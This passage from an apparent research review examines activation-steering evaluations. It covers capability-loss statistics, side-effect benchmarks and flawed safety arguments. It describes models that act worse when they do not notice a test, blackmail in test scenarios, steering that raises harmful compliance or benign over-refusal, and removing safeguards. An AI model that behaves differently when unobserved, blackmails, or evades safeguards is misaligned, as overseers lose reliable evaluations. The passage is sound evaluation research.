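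Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, also fix one steering strength per method before testing, but they choose the strength that controls behaviour best, without limiting capability loss. They then check capability and whether the control survives changes such as a role-playing prompt. This suits a company that has already settled on a strength. It is less fair as a comparison of methods, because a method that fails the capability check might have passed with slightly weaker steering.

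### Why a strict budget needs a larger test

The lower confidence bound depends on how many answers change as well as on the overall change in accuracy. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that only questions whose result flips carry information about which of two systems is better. If steering turns l right answers wrong and g wrong answers right, out of n questions, the bound is approximately

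(g − l)/n − 1.96 √(g + l)/n

The first term is the change in accuracy, and the second allows for chance. The factor of 1.96 gives the bottom of a 95% confidence interval. Raj estimated this interval by resampling the questions 10,000 times, which should give nearly the same answer.

Suppose a test has 1,500 questions, about as many as Raj used for MMLU. Steering turns 60 answers from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, a net loss of 15 correct answers, so accuracy falls by 1.0 percentage point. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √105 / 1,500, or about 1.3 points, which puts the lower bound on the change at about −2.3 points. The steering setting is therefore within a budget that allows a 3-point drop, but not one that allows only a 1-point drop.

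Now suppose nearly as many answers flip but steering does no net harm, with 52 answers lost and 52 gained. The bound is still about −1.3, so the setting again fails the 1-point budget. With 1,500 questions and no net change, a setting can pass only if at most 58 answers flip. A failure at 1 point may therefore mean only that the test was too small to rule out a 1-point loss.

This probably explains some of the failures in Raj's study, and Raj acknowledges that wide bounds may have contributed to the low pass rate at 1 point. Passing was also slightly harder on the new ARC-Challenge questions than on those used for selection, because there were 1,172 instead of 1,418. If 3.5% of answers flipped with no net change, the bound would be −0.97 points on the selection questions, just inside the budget, and −1.07 points on the new ones, just outside it.

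A larger test gives a tighter bound on capability loss. If steering flips 7% of answers but does no net harm, the test needs about 5,500 questions to give the setting an 80% chance of passing a 1-point budget, but only about 610 for a 3-point budget. At that pass rate, a harmless setting would pass three independent tests only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

These figures assume that the evaluator gives both versions of the model the same questions and compares their answers question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired method generally because it removes much of the noise without using more resources. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that a common way of adapting standard sample-size calculators to paired data gives only half the number of questions needed.

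### Losses outside the protected tests

Staying within a budget on three tests does not show that other abilities are intact. The 10-point average fall on GSM8K, mentioned earlier, came from settings chosen under the 3-point budget, which did not cover that test.

The GSM8K sample had only 64 questions, so each was worth about 1.6 points. If a fifth of the answers flipped, the sample could reliably detect only falls of about 16 points or more. The fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The average fall is more reliable than any single case, but Raj used the same 64 questions throughout, so an unusual sample would have affected every result. Pushes that were larger relative to the size of the activations tended to cause larger falls.

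A second unprotected test also showed some harm, with perplexity on Wikipedia text rising by 6.6% on average. The rise was closely related to the size of the push. Unlike the protected tests, GSM8K requires written working, so small losses at each step can add up, as they may after refusal ablation.

Changes in the target score can also fail to carry over to longer answers. Raj chose the steering settings using the probabilities that models gave to two fixed answers. A judge model then rated free-form responses from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours. Sycophancy moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the model was steered towards it or away from it.

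Those ratings may be slightly too high, because Raj removed 12 of the 288 comparisons, all from Llama 3.1, in which at least one response was still running at the limit of 4,096 tokens. A budget for a model that writes long answers should therefore include a test that requires them, and count a response that never ends as a failure.

### Comparing 23 methods

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to measure trade-offs more broadly. It applies 15 metrics to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One metric measures how clearly a response expresses the target concept, 11 measure side effects, and three measure how well a method works in other languages and with limited training data. For methods with adjustable strength, the team tested a range of values.

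Any activation-steering method that had more effect than a model-written prompt also had larger average side effects. Some results for the 9-billion-parameter model illustrate this, using 50 concepts and English instructions, with each quality rated from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a learned method that adjusts the steering at each token, and DiffMean adds an ordinary steering vector.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
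|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

DiffMean is worse than the model-written prompt in every column. A-PSR has more effect than that prompt but does more harm, so the choice between them depends on how much effect the engineer needs. The fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. It has about the same effect as A-PSR but reduces relevance much more, although fluency improves slightly. Prompting therefore has its own trade-off, and how it compares with steering depends on which prompt the evaluator uses.

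The task itself also causes some loss of relevance. If the concept is sailing and the question is about income tax, a response that brings in sailing will be less relevant whatever method the engineer uses to produce it.

### How much depends on the average

To combine the 11 side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

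Each d is one metric's loss as a share of its range, and an improvement counts as a negative loss. An average of 0.05 could mean that every metric got worse by 5% of its range, or that arithmetic accuracy fell by 55 points and nothing else changed.

The average also mixes disposition with competence. Five of the 11 metrics concern safety and reliability, such as social bias and how often the model refuses harmless requests. A 10-point rise in those refusals adds as much to the average as a 10-point fall in mathematics. To see how steering affected competence, an evaluator needs the separate curves for mathematics, knowledge and language understanding. Even those may miss some damage, because the mathematics test used only the easiest level of problems.

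To check whether the result depends on weighting the metrics equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method had both a larger effect and smaller side effects than the model-written prompt. When the weights were close to equal, essentially none did. When the weights heavily favored a few metrics, no other method beat the prompt on both in 89% of draws on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

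The finding is therefore fairly robust but modest. A method with more effect and more harm than the prompt is also unbeaten in this sense, so the prompt is not necessarily better than every other method. Some steering methods did better than the prompt on individual capability tests. The metrics also ranked the methods differently, and the ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. An engineer who mainly cares about one ability should check that ability's curve instead of relying on the average.

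Side effects also depend on the language of the test. On the smaller model, a method called HyperSteer raised concept expression by about 0.8 in English and in four other languages, but it reduced relevance by 0.34 in English and by an average of 0.72 in the other four. A company that checked its capability budget only in English could greatly underestimate the harm to users of other languages.

### How steering one behaviour changes others

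An average of side effects does not show whether they share a cause. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* looks for a common cause in measurements of 67 behaviours. The researchers steered about 50 of these in each model, using 96 prompts that ranged from coding problems to angry complaints. They varied the steering strength within limits that kept the text from degenerating, and a judge model rated every response for all 67 behaviours. The results form a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

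Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect. A typical effect changed the judge's rating by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, whereas random directions changed ratings by about 0.007. Some effects were much larger. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards minimal answers lowered its rating for giving examples by 0.92.

The effects often depended on which behaviour the researchers steered. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. An evaluator therefore can't infer one effect from the other, or from how similar the two steering vectors are.

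A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the table. It ranged from taking more initiative, giving more examples and explaining things step by step to giving short, punchy answers. Many vectors with unrelated names apparently also make a model more elaborate or more terse. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern explained only about 10% of the variance, so the pattern under steering does not simply reflect overlap between the judge's categories.

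Response length accounts for only part of the pattern, since a model based on it explained at most 19% of the variance in the steering effects. About half of the significant effects were mostly unrelated to the main pattern, so an evaluator who corrected for terseness would still have many other effects to check.

### Could terse answers lower reasoning scores?

A shift towards terseness might explain part of the fall on GSM8K. If a vector for some other behaviour also makes a model terse, the model may skip steps in its working and make more mistakes. Its scores on tests answered with a single letter would hardly change. This is still a hypothesis, because Raj does not report how long the GSM8K answers were and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* did not include a reasoning test.

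*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) provides the most direct support. Sun and colleagues built a vector from the difference between long and short reasoning on GSM8K problems and used it to steer three reasoning models. Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three, on both GSM8K and harder mathematics. Steering towards longer reasoning raised GSM8K accuracy in the two larger models, by about 10% in one of them, but lowered it by about 10% in the smallest. General damage from steering would not produce the gains in the larger models.

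Other results suggest that shorter reasoning is often harmless. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes steering a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to write less on GSM8K without losing accuracy. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the shortest of several attempts at the same mathematics question was right more often than a random one. The second result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because a short attempt may mean that the model found an easy route, and forcing a model to be brief would not give it one.

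*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models Raj steered, made the fewest errors on GSM8K when prompts asked for working of medium length. If medium-length working is best, steering could lower the score by making answers either too short or too long, which would fit the losses Raj found when steering behaviours both up and down. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds that the effect of length depends on how hard the question is.

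Raj's prompts also included eight worked examples, which may have kept the working close to its usual length. An evaluator could check this by counting the steps in the steered and unsteered answers. If terseness caused the losses, they should be largest where steering shortened the working most, and they should shrink in the equal-length comparison described earlier.

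## Safety claims that rest on steering results

Engineers building a product mostly need to know how much steering reduces a model's ability. Safety researchers also use steering experiments to argue that a model has good dispositions, or that it would behave worse if it thought nobody was testing it. Four common arguments of this kind rely on premises that ordinary capability scores can't support.

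### Harmful outputs fell, so the model is better disposed

1. After steering, the model produced fewer harmful outputs.
2. A better-disposed model would produce fewer harmful outputs.
3. So steering improved the model's disposition.

A drop in harmful outputs after steering does not establish that the model has become safer. A model also produces fewer harmful outputs if it refuses every request or becomes too confused to carry out a harmful task.

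Indiscriminate refusal is easy to detect with harmless requests. *PatchBench* (2026) compares against a refusal vector whose strength was chosen to maximise refusals of harmful prompts while limiting the loss of response quality. The vector still noticeably lowered performance on benign prompts. Li and Kasneci (2026) report a more extreme case in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, where they adjusted a corrigibility vector for Llama 3.1 8B to stop it from making the model easier to attack. When they dropped the constraints that protected the model's other behaviour, attacks succeeded slightly less often than on the unsteered model, but the refusal rate on benign requests rose by 50 percentage points.

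Lost ability is harder to exclude. Suppose a team steers a model against fraud, and the share of requests for scam emails that yield a usable scam falls from 36% to 9%. That share is

H = A × S

where A is how often the model attempts the task and S is how often an attempt succeeds. To estimate S, the team asks for honest fundraising emails that need the same length, personal detail and persuasiveness. The model writes a usable one 90% of the time before steering and 45% afterwards. If those rates carry over to scams, A was 36/90, or 40%, and is now 9/45, or 20%. The model is half as likely to try and half as likely to succeed.

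If the fundraising score had stayed at 90%, the whole fall in scams would have come from a change in the model's disposition, and if it had dropped to 22.5%, none of the fall would have. The team should run this check on the software that will serve the model, because Lu and colleagues found that activation capping reduced capability more when they switched to a faster program for running models.

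If a company always keeps the steering vector on, its model produces fewer scams whether the vector makes the model less willing to write them or less competent at it. But a fraudster who can repair a clumsy draft gets more use from a willing model that writes badly than from an unwilling one.

Even a real change of disposition may be narrower than "better disposed" suggests. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used five methods to steer three open models towards harmful compliance, away from hallucination or away from bias. They measured the effects on 17 datasets, covering behaviour from sycophancy to moral judgement, and summarised the side effects as

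E = √((1/n) Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)²)

Here yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring makes a gain of 10 points count as much as a loss of 10, so E measures how far behaviour moved but not whether it improved.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, along with moral and political judgements. In one set of runs, steering Llama 3.1 8B not to contradict its source text made it partly compliant with harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral dilemmas. A study that measured only hallucination would have missed these changes. Steering can also improve behaviour unexpectedly, as when one method of steering towards harmful compliance made two of the models less likely to shift the stance of an opinion when rewording it.

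Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so general damage is a poor explanation for most of these shifts. It is a more plausible explanation for the Llama result. Siu and colleagues normally discarded vectors that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, but they didn't apply this filter in the Llama runs. Side effects often more than doubled when they removed it.

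### General scores held, so the model is more willing to do harm

Steering can also unintentionally make a model more harmful. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and self-awareness, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent each model harmful requests, alone and inside two simple attack prompts, and measured the attack success rate, the share of intelligible responses that a judge model rated unsafe. Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack prompt, the changes were typically under 15 points.

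Li and colleagues attribute the increases to steering itself and not to a loss of general performance. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Steering made the models comply with more harmful requests.
2. Scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, hardly changed.
3. So steering did not damage the models' abilities.
4. So the extra compliance did not come from damage.

Steering caused the extra compliance, but it is unclear whether it made the models more willing to help with harm or less able to recognise it. Step 3 rules out reduced ability only if the two tests would have detected it.

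The table compares each model's unsteered scores with the range of its scores under six steering settings, which covered three of the nine traits in both directions.

| Model | MMLU unsteered | MMLU steered | TriviaQA unsteered | TriviaQA steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
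| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

Of the 36 steered MMLU scores, 28 moved by less than 5 points, as did every TriviaQA score. But some of that stability is uninformative. Gemma's MMLU score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had almost no room to fall. The Qwen models' TriviaQA scores stayed the same to the decimal, even for Qwen 7B, whose MMLU score moved by up to 12 points. The steering may never have affected those TriviaQA answers. Qwen 7B also scored far below the smaller Qwen 3B before steering, which suggests a problem with answer format that some vectors happened to reduce. On Llama 7B, all six settings lowered the MMLU score, by 3.6 to 8.5 points.

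Even if scores on both tests stayed exactly the same, steering could still have damaged the model's ability to recognize dangerous requests, which neither test measures. The model could answer every history question as before and no longer notice that someone is asking for help with a poisoning.

Making a model choose the more dangerous of two similar requests would test whether steering has changed its willingness to help with harmful requests or its ability to recognise them. For example, the two requests could be "How do I stop my neighbour's dog from barking?" and "How do I poison my neighbour's dog without getting caught?" If the steered model chooses as well as the unsteered one but then helps with the poisoning, it has become more willing to help with harmful requests. If it can no longer tell the requests apart, it has lost an ability that matters for safety, regardless of its MMLU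 score.

Li and colleagues' data on false refusals suggest that steering changed the models' willingness to comply. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector raised harmful compliance and reduced refusals of harmless requests. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered harmful compliance and increased refusals of harmless requests. Both patterns are consistent with a shift in the threshold for refusing, but only d′ for refusals could show whether the models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

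The steering vectors' overlap with the refusal direction partly explains their effects on attack success. Li and colleagues measured this overlap as cosine similarity. Under one attack, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models. But removing the overlapping part of each vector typically reduced its effect by only 15% to 25%. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the refusal direction may represent harm instead of refusal, so we can't tell from the overlap whether steering changed a model's willingness to comply or its recognition of harm.

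### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci's later study looked for a better direction to remove. They learned a direction r, of length 1, and subtracted the part of the steering vector v that lies along it:

v* = v − (r · v) r

They chose r to restore the unsteered model's tendency to begin a refusal when it receives a harmful request. The corrected vector also had to keep the model's responses to prompts about the target trait close to those under the original vector, without increasing refusals of benign requests.

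The table gives average attack success rates at α = 1 for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven attack conditions. The last column gives the change in the target trait as a share of the change under the original vector.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Corrected vector | Target effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 105% |
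| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 113% |

The correction also worked on three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used to find r. On borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, it raised false refusals by at most about 4 points compared with the original vector. Steering toward the trait therefore did not require most of the harmful compliance.

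This success doesn't show what the removed part did. Li and Kasneci searched for r using the probabilities of words that typically start a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot", and a direction that carries either willingness to refuse or recognition of harm could pass that search.

Under one attack, steering Qwen 7B with the original vector at α = 1.5 raised attack success by 27 points, and reversing the vector (α = −1.5) lowered it by 17. On Llama 8B, steering in either direction made the same attack more successful, by 37 and 13 points. The Qwen result is consistent with a shift in disposition. On Llama, steering probably raised attack success partly by disrupting the model, so it would be especially useful to test whether Llama still recognised harmful requests.

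### Behaviour changed when the model stopped noticing the test

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and they may behave better when they detect a test. To check whether they do, researchers build a steering vector from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then steer the model towards the real-user prompts during a safety test.

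1. Steering made the model say less often that it was being tested.
2. The steered model misbehaved more.
3. Steering affected behaviour only by reducing awareness of the test.
4. So the model behaves worse when it does not notice a test, and ordinary tests flatter it.

Researchers rarely state the third premise, but the conclusion depends on it. The vector might instead weaken refusal directly or make the model worse at understanding the scenario. A model that now fails to identify who an email would hurt may send it without any change in its motives.

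Anthropic published a test of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026. Suppressing representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some forms of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, according to a passage quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua notes that similar steering reduced talk of being tested in two earlier models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but sometimes increased misaligned responses in Sonnet 4.5 while having little effect on them in Opus 4.5. Hua tentatively suggests that changes in training left Opus 4.5 less reliant on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

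A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 procedure on GLM-5, an open model, using a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, describes one control vector made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. This vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail, and the model often said that it was in a test.

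This result undermines the third premise, because a vector can evidently change blackmail rates for reasons unrelated to its label. But the book vector may have affected blackmail partly through awareness, because it also changed how often the model mentioned a test. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting a real tendency to behave differently in tests.

To check for serious damage, the team ran MATH, a mathematics test, and BFCL, a test of calling software functions. Neither measures whether the model understood the blackmail story. The evaluator should also ask the steered model who holds the compromising information, what would happen if the model sent the message, and whether the company's rules allow it. If the steered model gets these questions wrong and the unsteered model gets them right, confusion would be a serious rival explanation for its change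 in behavior. The evaluator should ask the same questions under each control vector.

There is also direct evidence that these vectors can affect refusal more clearly than awareness. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), researchers steered a 64-layer model away from evaluation awareness and compared its responses to 528 questions with and without steering. Refusals fell by more than chance could plausibly explain (p < 0.0001), but the fall in stated awareness was uncertain (p = 0.073). Someone who saw only the fall in refusals might conclude that the model refuses mainly because it thinks it is being tested. The researchers steered only some layers because steering all 64 had produced incoherent text, so it is realistic to worry that strong steering also impairs the model's understanding.

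### When the model notices but doesn't mention it

If steering leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, that does not rule out that the model adapts to tests, because it may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

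*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* uses a model organism, which is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. This one learned to add type annotations to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. A steering vector made it act as if deployed, so steering can work when researchers know what behaviour to expect.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that signals its awareness of being evaluated on many kinds of question. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The table shows how often it added the symbol, first with a prompt saying that it belonged to this family, then with steering towards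 deployment, and finally with an added statement that it was not being evaluated.

| Questions | Family prompt only | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

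Steering almost eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but nine in ten MMLU answers still had it. If a developer's vector for suppressing test recognition were as uneven in its effects, a steered model could keep behaving well because it still recognised the test.

The model organism is a limited guide to safety tests. Its symbol appeared on the kinds of question that led the original Qwen model to mention test questions, but not on those that led it to express suspicion about someone's intent. This may be why the symbol was so rare on harmful requests. Steering may also have a different effect on a model that treats a request as a trap.

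Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for reading awareness from the activations, but none solved the problem. The best method in each family predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. The vector they used for steering had a median of only 0.49, so a vector can change a behaviour without reliably measuring it.

A stronger test would steer the model in one condition and, in another, rewrite the scenario to look more like ordinary use without changing the choice it presents. Both changes are meant to make the model less aware that it is being tested. Reduced awareness is the best explanation if misbehaviour rises in both conditions, the model still answers the comprehension questions, and matched control vectors have a much smaller effect. If misbehaviour rises only under steering, the vector's other effects remain a plausible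 explanation.

### Removing safeguards costs ability, so the risk is limited

1. An intervention that removed a model's safeguards also lowered its ability.
2. A less able model can give less help with harmful tasks.
3. So the model poses limited risk even if someone removes its safeguards.

The measured loss of competence may be due to a crude intervention, and someone else might remove the model's safeguards with less loss. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2026 that stronger models lose less ability when their safeguards are bypassed, and advised against relying on that loss in a safety case.

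The ability a model retains after steering, rather than the size of the loss, is also the right quantity to compare with a danger threshold. If a model that scores 90% on a dangerous task loses a fifth of its ability, it still scores 72%. A weaker model that scores 60% and loses nothing is less capable of harm, but a report on losses alone would make it look more dangerous.

A developer can test the argument with a helpful-only version of the model, provided that training it to comply did not reduce its ability. If that version scores below the threshold even with good prompts and enough room to reason, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability, and the safety case does not need to rely on the loss of competence. If it scores above the threshold, the case has to rest on how hard the safeguards are to remove. An outside evaluator who lacks such a version can correct the score with matched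 harmless questions, but the result still reflects only what that evaluator managed to elicit.
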